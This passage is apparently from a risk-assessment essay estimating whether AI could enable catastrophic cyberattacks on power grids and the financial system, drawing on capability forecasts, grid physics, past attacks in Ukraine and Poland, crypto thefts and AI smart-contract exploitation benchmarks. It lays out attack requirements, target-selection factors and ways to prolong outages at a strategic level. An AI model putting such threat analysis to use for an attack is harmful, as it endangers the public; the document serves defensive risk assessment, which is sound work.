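Tasks that resist automatic checking may be a bigger obstacle, because developers can't easily score a model's attempts. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by automatic tests. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, predicts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Even on those tasks, it predicts a 90% horizon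 of hours or days.

The usual reply is that skill gained on checkable tasks spreads to other work. Halstead cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. But those tasks were checkable too, so the results don't show how far the skill spreads.

### AI speeding up AI research

The main argument for faster progress is that better AI makes AI research more productive, which leads to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Their condition, in simplified form, is:

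r × e × c > 1

Here r is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% growth in research effort. They set r at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that c, the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, is 6.5. Finally, e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index. For r × c × e to exceed 1, e must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

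Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional point actually makes engineers about 9% faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast, and a 9% gain compounded over 16 points is about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain per point smaller, but they also think the gain per point is increasing.

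Anthropic's staff have since estimated a twelvefold productivity gain from a newer internal model. Taken literally, that gain would pass the 15% threshold if the model scored less than about 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the estimate is also self-reported and probably overstates the effect on research.

Other evidence points towards a stronger loop. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave an 8% chance.

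Premise 1 could hold even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining, because companies are still adding staff and chips. Time horizons have been doubling every few months even though, on these estimates, the loop is not self-sustaining. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also allows for rapid progress without self-amplification. But it shows that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, so steady progress over the next year would not rule it out.

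Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate in narrow, easily checked skills than in broad ones, at least in the near term. If so, the acceleration would help attackers more with the easily checked parts of an intrusion than with the rest.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

METR's first estimate of the trend, published in March 2025, was too slow. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and a doubling time of seven months, which implies a horizon of under 3 hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, more than four times as long. Even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5 hours, was well above the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

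Forecasts of what AI would do in the workplace have more often been too fast than too slow. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, placed full automation of coding in early 2027. AI Futures now puts progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, that milestone would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical. No model yet meets Epoch AI's standard for an employee, so Anthropic's date looks too early.

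Forecasters' revisions show how uncertain these dates are. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model. About three months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median forecasts earlier by roughly a year and a half. Because forecasts can shift this much in three months, a 2028 forecast is not very different from a 2030 one.

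### What the five-year claim requires

To reach a 50% horizon of one work-year on METR's tasks by November 2031, five years from November 2026, horizons must double about every 9 months, which is slower than any rate METR has reported. With the corrections for top engineers and 80% success, they must double about every 5 months, and on OpenAI's real tasks about every 6. The recent pace of 4 to 5 months is just fast enough, but the average since 2019, 196 days (about 6.4 months), is too slow. AI is therefore more likely than not to match top engineers at coding within five years, and most of the forecasts above also fall within that period. For most computer work the odds are closer to even, because AI must also improve at tasks that can't be checked automatically.

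Several observations by the end of 2027 would count against it:

- The best model's 50% horizon on METR-style tasks is still below about 140 hours. Growth since February 2026 would then have been slower than the 196-day trend.
- OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. They managed 35% in October 2026, and the recent pace implies about two-thirds by the end of 2027.
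- Engineers at AI companies still work only two or three times as fast with AI as without it. Kokotajlo's estimates imply a speedup of about 11 by then.
- AI still loses clearly to experienced staff on design and research judgement when reviewers don't know who did the work.

Slow progress would be weaker evidence against AI matching top engineers within five years if a government or the companies had deliberately limited training, because the earlier pace could resume once they lifted the limits.

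## Working out what a large attack on an electric grid requires

If AI comes to match top engineers, whether it could black out a region depends on premise 2, that attacking a grid is mostly computer work. An assessor can check that premise by listing what a large blackout requires and marking which items someone could do using only a computer. The list has to start with physics, because a grid has defences unrelated to computer security.

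### How a grid stays up

Power stations generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it across the country, and distribution networks deliver it to customers at lower voltages. A grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match demand from second to second. Large generators turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to a grid frequency of 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. They slow down when demand exceeds generation, which lowers the frequency, and speed up when generation exceeds demand, which raises it.

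The energy stored in the spinning machines slows these changes. When a grid suddenly loses some generation, the frequency at first falls at roughly this rate:

fall per second = f × lost power ÷ (2 × H × total power)

Here f is the normal frequency and H is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could supply the grid's full output. Suppose a hypothetical European grid runs at 30 gigawatts (GW), has an H of 4 seconds, and loses 3 GW. Its frequency falls by 0.625 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz, where European grids start cutting off customers automatically, in 1.6 seconds. On a grid ten times as large, the same loss would take 16 seconds to lower the frequency to 49 Hz. This is one reason countries connect their grids.

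No operator can respond in 1.6 seconds, so the first responses are automatic. Batteries and power stations held in reserve raise their output. Operators plan these reserves hours to days ahead, using the demand forecasts that CSIS's *AI for the Grid* describes. If the reserves aren't enough, automatic load shedding cuts off some customers to keep the rest supplied. Britain lost two large generators almost at once in August 2019, and load shedding cut off about a million people. UK Construction Media's *Power outtage trivial compared to directed cyberattack* reported that power returned after two hours.

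A protective relay monitors a line, transformer or generator and disconnects it if the current, voltage or frequency leaves the safe range. Each disconnection puts more strain on the equipment still running, which other relays may then disconnect too. An outage that spreads this way is called a cascading blackout. Because the relays also protect most of the equipment from damage, operators can use it again within hours.

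Restarting a grid is slow because most power stations need outside electricity to start. Operators begin with the few that don't, called black-start plants. They build a small working grid around each one, add customers and generators in steps that keep supply and demand balanced, and then join the small grids together.

Triggering an outage, sustaining it and destroying equipment are therefore separate tasks. To trigger a cascade, an attacker has to disconnect enough of the grid faster than reserves and load shedding can compensate. To sustain the outage, the attacker has to keep defeating the people working to restore power, who can reach the equipment. Destroying equipment would extend the outage without further effort, because transformers can take years to replace, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes. But the attacker would first have to get past the relays, which are designed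 to prevent such damage.

### Why a huge outage can be short

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. It was not an attack. Spain's government reported in *Council of Ministers* (La Moncloa, 2025) that the country's largest ever cybersecurity investigation had found no evidence of one, though it did find security weaknesses.

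*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, reconstructs the cascade. At 12:32:57, generators in Granada supplying 355 megawatts (MW) disconnected. Another 727 MW in Badajoz followed 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. These losses totaled about 2,000 MW, or 8% of the 25,638 MW that Spain eventually lost, according to Digital Substation. By 12:33:21, Spain's alternating-current links to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

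Excessive voltage drove the cascade. Generators disconnected to prevent damage, which removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers, could not stop this because it is designed for a shortage of power. It may even have raised the voltage, since lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages. Operators had other equipment for lowering the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand and ran out of time.

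The same 8% loss might have done little on another day, so it does not show that a cascade is easy to trigger. That day, voltages had been varying noticeably since 10:30, many generators' protection settings did not match the grid's needs, and renewable generators were not adjusting to the voltage. An attacker could not have arranged all of this, and ENTSO-E has recommended fixes for each problem.

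The recovery was quick for an outage of this size. ENTSO-E (2025) reported that two black-start plants in Portugal failed at first and then succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26. Operators finished restoring the transmission grid at 00:22 in Portugal and at about 04:00 in Spain, roughly 12 and 16 hours after the blackout began. They could restore it this quickly because most of the equipment was undamaged and nobody was trying to stop them. To make an outage last a week, an attacker would have to damage more of the equipment, obstruct the restoration, or both.

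### What human attackers have managed

The public record of attacks on grids is short, and its numbers are small:

| Attack | Known preparation | Effect | Length of outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Six months or more | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to 6 hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Probably months | Kyiv lost about a fifth of its power | About 1 hour |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | About four months | Outage of unpublished size | Unpublished |
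| Poland, December 2025: at least 30 wind and solar farms | At least three weeks at some sites | Operators lost remote contact, but generation continued | None |
| Poland, December 2025: large heat and power plant | Up to nine months | Security software blocked the attack | None |
| Poland, December 2025: smaller heat and power plant | 11 days | A steam turbine stopped, but no customers lost supply | None |

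In 2015, Russian military hackers broke into three Ukrainian distribution companies. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they targeted the substations that lower the voltage for delivery to customers. Staff restored power after six hours by driving to the substations and switching it back on by hand. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses this case to argue that AI-enhanced attacks could be even more devastating. That may be true, but the 2015 outage affected only part of one country and was far from a catastrophe.

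The 2016 attack, which hit a single transmission substation near Kyiv, was smaller than the 2015 attack but more ambitious. Some online accounts wrongly give it the 2015 figure of 225,000 customers. Its malware could send commands to grid equipment automatically, and one part was meant to disable protective relays, apparently so that restoring power would damage the equipment. That part failed because of programming mistakes. A better programmer might have avoided them, so the skill described in premise 1 could have made this attack worse.

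In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders stopped an attack that used an updated version of the 2016 malware. The group behind it caused an outage that October. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, concluded that the intrusion had begun by June and that the outage coincided with Russian missile strikes. The missiles did far more damage to Ukraine's grid that autumn than the hackers did. The group, one of the world's most experienced, had seven years to improve on its 2015 attack but, according to published accounts, never exceeded it. Restraint can't explain much of this, since Russia was bombing the same grid.

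The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, describes the newest attacks. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers damaged control and communication equipment at 30 wind and solar farms. At least some of the work was automated. The analyses found that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. Reaching that many sites took considerable coordination, but the sites were small and the grid had enough reserves.

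The same attackers tried to erase data at a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers. Intruders had entered its network in March, although CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people. The attackers' data-wiping program started on more than 100 machines before security software detected it altering decoy files and stopped it. They tried a modified version that day, which also failed. They attacked a manufacturer on the same date, and part of the destructive code used there appeared to come from a language model. That part ran more slowly than a simpler design would have.

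CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The attackers reached it from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with both. They spent a week exploring, returned at about 5:30 on the morning of the attack, and stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Staff began recovery work at around 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. The attackers left at about 10:10. No customers lost heat or electricity.

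The attack on this plant is the clearest public example of attackers working against the people restoring service. The attackers had locked controllers and changed settings to slow the recovery, but staff reset the equipment and loaded saved copies of its programs. Staff got the plant working without knowing the real cause, which they believed was a contractor's mistake, but the reset erased evidence that investigators later wanted.

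Attackers can disrupt a single site for longer. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) relays a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers forced a British power plant to shut down for four days. But grids keep reserves so that customers don't notice when one plant stops.

### What $100 billion of damage would take

The study by GovAI starts with a loss and works back to the attack. For its scenario, a week-long American blackout that costs $100 billion, the arithmetic is simple:

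100 million people × 7 days = 700 million person-days

$100 billion ÷ 700 million = about $143 per person-day

This rate is plausible. The American economy produces roughly $240 per person per day, so the rate implies a loss of about 60% of normal output. Some work would continue during a blackout and people would make up some of the rest later, but spoiled food and damaged property would add to the cost. A constant rate is a simplification, though. The second week without power would probably cost more per day than the first few hours, as fuel for backup generators runs out and water systems fail.

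The scenario comes to 16.8 billion person-hours without power. The 2015 outage in Ukraine came to at most 1.35 million customer-hours, assuming all 225,000 affected customers lost power for the full six hours. The scenario is about 12,400 times larger, consistent with the four orders of magnitude GovAI reports. A customer is often a whole household, and if each represents 2.5 people, the ratio falls to about 5,000, which still rounds to four orders of magnitude.

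The Iberian blackout is a more useful comparison because it shows how much of the gap an attacker could close with a cascade alone. About 46 million people live in mainland Spain and 10 million in mainland Portugal. If none of them got power back until the transmission grid was fully working, the outage totaled about 860 million person-hours. That is more than 600 times the Ukrainian total but only about a twentieth of the $100 billion scenario. Many people got power back sooner, so the true share is smaller. A cascade could therefore cut power to as many people as the scenario needs, but not for long enough.

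GovAI examines two ways to cause the longer outage. An attacker could physically damage critical grid equipment, so that the outage lasts until utilities repair or replace it, or trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. GovAI finds no single technical bottleneck in either and concludes that the main difficulty is probably coordinating the work across dozens to hundreds of sites.

The study found no single bottleneck, so an AI model's failure on a test of one skill is not reassuring, because the model may still help with many other parts of the attack. Even a model that passes may not be able to combine those parts. Assessors would need to test whether a model can run a long operation at many sites, as well as whether it can break into one.

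GovAI judges that attacks causing $10 billion in damage appear qualitatively easier than larger ones, which also makes them more useful for setting thresholds. At $143 per person-day without power, $10 billion is 70 million person-days, such as 10 million people losing power for a week or 70 million for a day. The Iberian blackout came to at most 36 million person-days. A cascade about twice that size could reach $10 billion without destroying any equipment or lasting into a second day.

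*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* includes an even smaller scenario. A leading state attacker removes 3 to 5 GW of demand from the American grid and cuts off about 1 million customers, aiming to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. At GovAI's rate, and assuming 2.5 people per customer, this outage would cost around $360 million a day, so it would take nearly three days to cause $1 billion in losses. Even this attacker would have to sustain the outage, damage equipment, or hope that a short blackout caused unusually large losses.

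### Lloyd's scenario and the generator test

The best-known estimate for a grid attack comes from a 2015 scenario by Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and the University of Cambridge, in which hackers black out 15 American states and Washington, DC. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout Lloyd's Report on Implications of Attack on U.S. Power Grid* reports that 93 million people lose power and losses reach as much as a trillion dollars. In the scenario, malware damages 50 generators with a combined output of 18,000 MW, about 10% of the region's capacity, and the rest of the regional grid fails. In the middle version, operators restore half the supply within 3 days and 90% within 21 days.

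These numbers can be converted to person-days to compare them with GovAI's. If power returns steadily between those points, the average person goes without it for about 7.7 days during the three weeks, and the total is around 710 million person-days, close to GovAI's 700 million. Lloyd's put the direct losses at $130 billion, or about $183 per person-day, and the total at $544 billion including knock-on effects over five years. Because the outages are similar in size, most of the difference between the two studies' headline losses comes from what they count. Neither study shows that such an outage is likely, because both describe what would happen if an attack succeeded.

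The Lloyd's scenario assumes that malware can destroy 50 generators, that losing them would black out the region, and that the outage would then last for weeks.

The usual evidence that malware can destroy a generator is the Aurora test, which Idaho National Laboratory carried out for the US Department of Homeland Security in 2007. Engineers used only computer commands to disconnect a diesel generator and reconnect it out of step with the grid several times. The resulting forces wrecked the generator within minutes.

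The Aurora testers already controlled the generator and had disabled the protection that would normally prevent such damage. A remote attacker would have to do both unnoticed at a working power station, and the test did not show that this was possible. It also involved a single generator of about 2.25 MW, whereas the Lloyd's scenario assumes success against 50 that average 360 MW, some of which would presumably have different equipment and settings. Aurora shows that the first assumption is possible, but it is weak evidence that anyone could carry out an attack on this scale.

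The second assumption is easier to accept. Grid operators plan for the sudden loss of their largest units, but 18,000 MW is many times the size of any single unit. The Iberian grid collapsed after losing a smaller share of its generation, though only because of existing voltage problems. A well-run grid might survive by cutting off some customers, but a regional blackout would not be surprising.

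The third assumption is the weakest, because most of the region's generators would still work. The Lloyd's percentages imply that the region has 180 GW of capacity. If that exceeds peak demand by 15% (the reserve margin), peak demand is about 157 GW. Losing 18 GW would leave 162 GW, just enough for the busiest hour of the year. In practice, some plants would be closed for maintenance, and the North American regulator NERC has projected shortages in several regions under extreme conditions, so utilities might have to ration power by cutting off areas in turn. But the lost capacity alone would not leave half the customers without electricity for days. For that, an attacker would have to disable about half of the region's roughly 680 large generators, rather than 50.

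Lloyd's also attributes the delay partly to utilities' reluctance to reconnect generators until they understood what had damaged the others. An attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company, gives this some support. After criminals attacked its office computers in 2021, the company shut down its pipeline as a precaution and left it closed for about six days, although the attack had not reached the pipeline's controls. At the Polish plant, by contrast, staff restarted equipment before anyone had identified an attack. Operators who had just seen dozens of generators destroyed would surely be more cautious, but a government facing hospitals without power would push them to accept more risk than Colonial did. A delay of several days is believable, but three weeks would probably require further attacks during the recovery.

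### Which requirements are computer work

These cases and scenarios let us examine premise 2 one requirement at a time. The list is for a $100 billion attack. Smaller attacks need fewer sites and may not have to meet the requirements in the later rows.

| Requirement | Could AI do it from a computer? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the office networks of many utilities | Yes | Defenders' basic security |
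| Reaching and mapping the plant networks | Mostly | Unfamiliar equipment and separated networks |
| Writing code for many types of equipment | Mostly | Realistic testing needs the equipment or a good simulator |
| Predicting how the whole grid will react | Partly | Confidential data, and no chance to rehearse |
| Staying undetected until every site is ready | Partly | Detection at one site can warn the others |
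| Acting at all the sites together | Yes | Lost access at some sites |
| Finding the grid in a vulnerable state | No | Weather, demand and operators' decisions |
| Destroying large equipment | Partly | Protection, some of it with no network connection |
| Defeating the recovery | Partly | Staff on site can work by hand |
| Accepting the risk of retaliation | No | A decision for whoever directs the attack |

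Gaining access to a utility's network seems to be the smallest obstacle. Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting US undersecretary of energy, told Semafor that hackers have probably already entered the office networks of critical infrastructure and are waiting. He was particularly worried about grids that serve key military installations. Small rural utilities with one IT worker manage some of these grids. Yet the United States has not yet had a large-scale breach of its grid, so access is evidently not enough. Attackers may lack the means to do more, or they may be saving their access for a war.

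How much AI would help attackers depends mostly on how it affects coordination. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI programs could coordinate assaults on many targets at once, letting individuals cause disruption that only governments could cause before. The Polish attacks allow a rough estimate of the time this would save. The attackers spent 11 days in and around the smaller plant's network. At that pace, one team would need about three years to attack 100 sites in turn, while 100 copies of an equally capable AI could do it in 11 days. If each site took nine months, as the large plant may have, the team would need 75 years and the copies nine months.

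This comparison understates the difficulty for AI because it treats each site as a separate job. Intruders who stay in a network for nine months spend much of that time waiting, and running more copies of an AI doesn't make waiting safer. The attacker must also choose the right sites by working out which combination of failures would bring down the grid and keep it down, using incomplete data and a model of the grid that nobody can check before the attack. An error in that plan would affect every copy. The chance that many footholds all survive until the same day must be calculated separately, as part of the estimate of probability.

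Changes to the grid also affect how much coordination an attack requires. Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) argues that solar panels, batteries and dispersed control systems can make the American grid more resilient, because attackers would have to disrupt many more targets. The Polish attacks support this, since losing 30 farms would not have threatened the grid. But dispersal protects a grid less when the sites share weaknesses. CERT Polska reports that facilities in the industry commonly share accounts and passwords, and every affected farm had the same type of firewall. If 1,000 small sites share a weakness, breaking into all of them may take little more skill than breaking into one.

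Premise 2 is weakest on recovery. In Ukraine, people restored power by hand, and in Poland they restarted the plant while the attackers were still connected. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes human operators as a non-digital barrier between attackers and the effects they want, and as a means of resilience during and after an attack. It warns that adding AI to critical systems could make them more vulnerable and less resilient. If utilities replace local staff with remote automation, more of the recovery will take place on computers an attacker can reach. Premise 2 could therefore become more accurate even if attackers' AI stopped improving.

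## Working out what a large attack on the financial system requires

Money in a bank is a record on a computer, so premise 2, that an attack is mostly computer work, fits the financial system better than it fits a grid. But a bank can also correct a record much faster than a utility can replace a transformer. How these two facts balance depends on what the attacker is trying to do:

- steal money
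- stop payments or settlement (the exchange of money and securities that completes a trade)
- corrupt the records of who owns what
- set off a run, in which customers all withdraw money at once, or a market crash.

Theft has the longest history, but it mostly moves money from one owner to another. The other three can stop people from paying or trading even if nothing was stolen from them, so they are more likely to cause a loss on the $100 billion scale of the grid scenario.

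### Stealing money

A thief has to get into a system that can send payments, produce an order that it accepts as genuine, and move the money out of reach before anyone reverses the payment. Computer skill may be enough for the first two steps, but the third depends on how quickly other firms react.

In February 2016, hackers inside the network of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders, worth about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held the central bank's dollars. The New York Fed paid five of them, worth $101 million, and stopped the other 30. About $20 million came back from Sri Lanka after a bank noticed a misspelled name. The thieves kept the remaining $81 million, 8.5% of what they had tried to take, and moved most of it through casinos in the Philippines. *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020) lists this among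 the few attacks on finance with public details.

The largest recent thefts hit cryptocurrency exchanges, companies that hold and trade digital coins for their customers:

| Theft | Amount | Stopped, frozen or returned | Way in | AI shown to play a part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | $951 million attempted | About $870 million | The bank's own network | No |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | Under 4% frozen after two months | A supplier of wallet software | No |
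| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 billion (estimate) | About $3 billion | An engineer's laptop and other points | No |

*Cyber Heist*, by Yaffe-Bellany and Volz, reports that the hackers tricked Bybit's chief executive into approving a transaction that looked routine but gave them control of the exchange's system. The Computer Crime Research Center's *Binance Hit by Record $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) reports that the intruder at Binance used an engineer's laptop to reach an internal service and submit withdrawals from it. Within about half an hour, the attackers were producing valid signatures on several blockchains, the shared public ledgers that record who owns each coin. Analytics firms attribute both thefts to a North Korean group, and the FBI has reportedly confirmed North Korea's role in the Binance theft.

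According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance hit by record USD 6.3 billion hack*, the $6.3 billion is Binance's estimate of the impact, not a confirmed amount stolen. The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis put the amount stolen at $5.9 billion.

The evidence that AI played a part at Binance is thin. Chainalysis saw thousands of transactions in a short period and inferred that the thieves were using automation to hide the trail, but an ordinary script can do that without AI. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz quote experts who believe that AI is helping crypto thieves in general, which doesn't show that it was used at Binance. Binance has promised a technical account of the intrusion, which may change this assessment.

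How much a victim can recover depends largely on what the thieves take. Stablecoins are digital coins tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, and the companies that issue them can freeze them. The Paypers' *Binance hit by USD 6.3 bln hack tied to North Korea* (2026) reports that Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion and Circle froze more than $800 million, but $2.4 billion had already moved into coins that no issuer controls. Nobody can freeze ether, which made up most of what the Bybit thieves took.

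The Binance theft, the largest on record, took about 4% of the $163 billion that the exchange held for its customers, and Binance has promised to cover the loss. Bitcoin fell by more than 3%, but the exchange did not collapse and no wider crisis followed. Thieves also have a reason to avoid causing a crisis, because they need working markets to spend or exchange the money.

### Experiments with smart contracts

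A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to its code. An attacker can steal from one entirely by computer, without deceiving any staff, and often nobody can reverse the payment. Researchers can safely test whether AI models can do this by copying the state of a blockchain onto a private computer and counting how much simulated money a model takes.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a test built from about 120 flaws that human auditors had found. In the part of the test that required a working theft, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited about 72% of the flaws, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, exploited about 32%.

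Researchers working with Anthropic published a larger experiment in December 2025, using 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Together, ten models exploited 207 of them and took $550 million in simulated money. Some of that success may have come from reading about the older thefts in training, so the researchers looked separately at thefts that happened after the models' training data ended. On those, the best models took up to $4.6 million.

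They also ran two models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 altogether. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so a thief would have profited by $218. This is good evidence that a model can find and exploit an unknown flaw without help, but poor evidence of large losses, at least for models of that generation.

In July 2025, the computer scientists Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou tested an agent called A1, which succeeded on 17 of 27 contracts in an existing benchmark. They also calculated that an attacker searching for flaws could break even by finding one worth about $6,000, while a defender needed one worth about $60,000, because a company that rewards people for reporting flaws might pay only a tenth of the money at risk. Owners can correct this imbalance by searching their own contracts before launch, when one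 cheap run protects all the money that customers will later deposit.

All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so current ones would presumably do better. A bigger limitation is that the experiments tested attacks on flaws in smart contracts, while the largest crypto breaches of 2026 came from stolen credentials and compromised devices, according to the security firm CertiK, cited in The National. Even an AI that was perfect at exploiting contracts would need other skills to steal from an exchange like Binance.

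### Stopping payments or settlement

To stop payments, an attacker has to disable a bank, a settlement firm or a technology supplier that many banks share, and keep it disabled while staff try to work around the problem.

In November 2023, criminals used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against the American brokerage arm of the Chinese bank ICBC. The attack left the broker unable to settle its clients' trades in US government bonds electronically. It temporarily owed the settlement bank BNY Mellon about $9 billion, and its parent company put in money to cover the debt. Staff reportedly sent some settlement details by messenger on a USB stick. Clients moved trades to other firms, and the bond market kept working. No public evidence showed that the attackers used AI.

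Baker and Lee (2026), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, cite the ICBC case as one of several showing that attacks have reached almost every layer of the financial system. The damage can also start outside the system. Fliegelman and Stemp, in *The Cyberattack on Change Healthcare*, describe how a February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American company, disrupted payments across the healthcare sector.

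Eisenbach and colleagues estimate how far the damage would spread if an attack hit one of the five most active US banks. They use 2018 records from Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks, which carried about $2.8 trillion a day. A bank must instruct Fedwire to send a payment, but it receives payments automatically. A bank whose computers are down therefore becomes what they call a "liquidity black hole", because it keeps taking in money that it cannot pass on.

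In a hypothetical example with four banks, Bank A normally pays $40 billion a day to B, $20 billion to C and $3 billion to D, and receives the same amount from each. The payments among B, C and D cancel out. An attack then stops A from sending payments, while the others keep paying. Eisenbach and colleagues count a bank as impaired if its reserves, the money it keeps at the central bank, end the day more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days. If B's reserves average $100 billion with a standard deviation of $15 billion, B is impaired if it ends the day with less than $70 billion.

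| Bank | Usual reserves ($ billion) | Impaired below | After day 1 | After day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (attacked) | 100 | – | 163 | 226 |
| B | 100 | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| D | 10 | 6 | 7 | 4 |

Only B is impaired after the first day, but all three are impaired after the second if their thresholds stay the same. The total stays at $290 billion, so no money has disappeared, but too much of it is stuck at A. The central bank could bring the impaired banks back up to their thresholds by lending $10 billion on day 1, or a total of $62 billion by day 2, and A could repay everyone once its systems worked again.

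B is one bank in three, but if it owned $1 trillion of the three banks' $1.5 trillion in assets, two-thirds of the banking system by size would be impaired on day 1. Similarly, Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that stopping one of the top five banks for a day would impair about 6% of institutions but 38% of bank assets, not counting the victim's own. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (2022), gives an estimate of 31% of the network. If the outage lasted five days, the shortfall would grow from $122 billion to about $1 trillion.

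A bank is "impaired" when its reserves are unusually low for that bank, which does not mean that it is bankrupt or even unable to pay. The 38% therefore measures how widely the strain would spread, not the share of the banking system that would fail.

The estimate also assumes that other banks keep paying the victim. In the example, if B, C and D stopped paying A, their reserves would stay at the usual level, but A's customers would not receive those payments, so the harm would move from the banks to them. In a harsher version, banks that notice a large gap in their incoming payments stop paying everyone. This barely raises the share of impaired banks, but the unmade payments can exceed 2.5 times the country's daily GDP. That is only about 7% of one day's traffic on Fedwire, which normally carries about 34 times daily GDP. Most of the unmade payments would be transfers between banks, although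 some of those support business activity indirectly.

The impact of an attack also depends on what the attacker knows. Choosing one of the busy days identified in published research raises the impact by about 11%. Knowing when the target bank makes its largest payments raises it by about 25%, and choosing the worst day for the whole network raises it by about 63%. An AI that could read a bank's internal files quickly would help most with learning when that bank makes its largest payments. Vulnerability also rises during financial stress. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) found that it was about 50% greater at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic than during the rest of 2020.

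The attacker also does not have to break into a giant bank. On 23 of 250 days, disabling a well-chosen group of banks with under $10 billion in assets each would have impaired one of the top five banks. When Eisenbach and colleagues included the American branches of foreign banks, the number rose to 180 days, and on half of those days disabling one or two institutions would have been enough. A technology supplier used by several large and medium-sized banks would be an even better target, because its failure would impair an average of 60% of bank assets. Baker and Lee identify Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple as major sources of this shared risk.

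*The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2025) studies a real attack that forced a supplier to banks offline for several days. As the model predicts, banks that used the supplier struggled to send payments, and banks that did not use it ran short of money and had to borrow or draw on reserves. But backup plans at the banks and the supplier reduced the effect by more than half, and payments after normal hours helped prevent further spread. The model is therefore right about how an attack spreads but probably overstates the effect, because it assumes the victim has no backup.

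### Testing Lloyd's $3.5 trillion scenario

Lloyd's of London, which produced the 2015 grid scenario, published one for a major payments system in October 2023, again with the University of Cambridge. It put the loss to the world economy at $3.5 trillion over five years. This figure is a weighted average of three versions, ranging from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Since no version costs less than $2.2 trillion, the worst one can have a weight of at most about 9%:

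(3.5 − 2.2) ÷ (16 − 2.2) = 0.094

World output was about $105 trillion in 2023, so a loss of $3.5 trillion equals about 12 days of output. A payments failure would not stop all production. If it stopped a fifth, and nobody made up the lost work later, the outage would have to last about two months to cause that loss. If people made up half of the lost work, it would have to last about four months.

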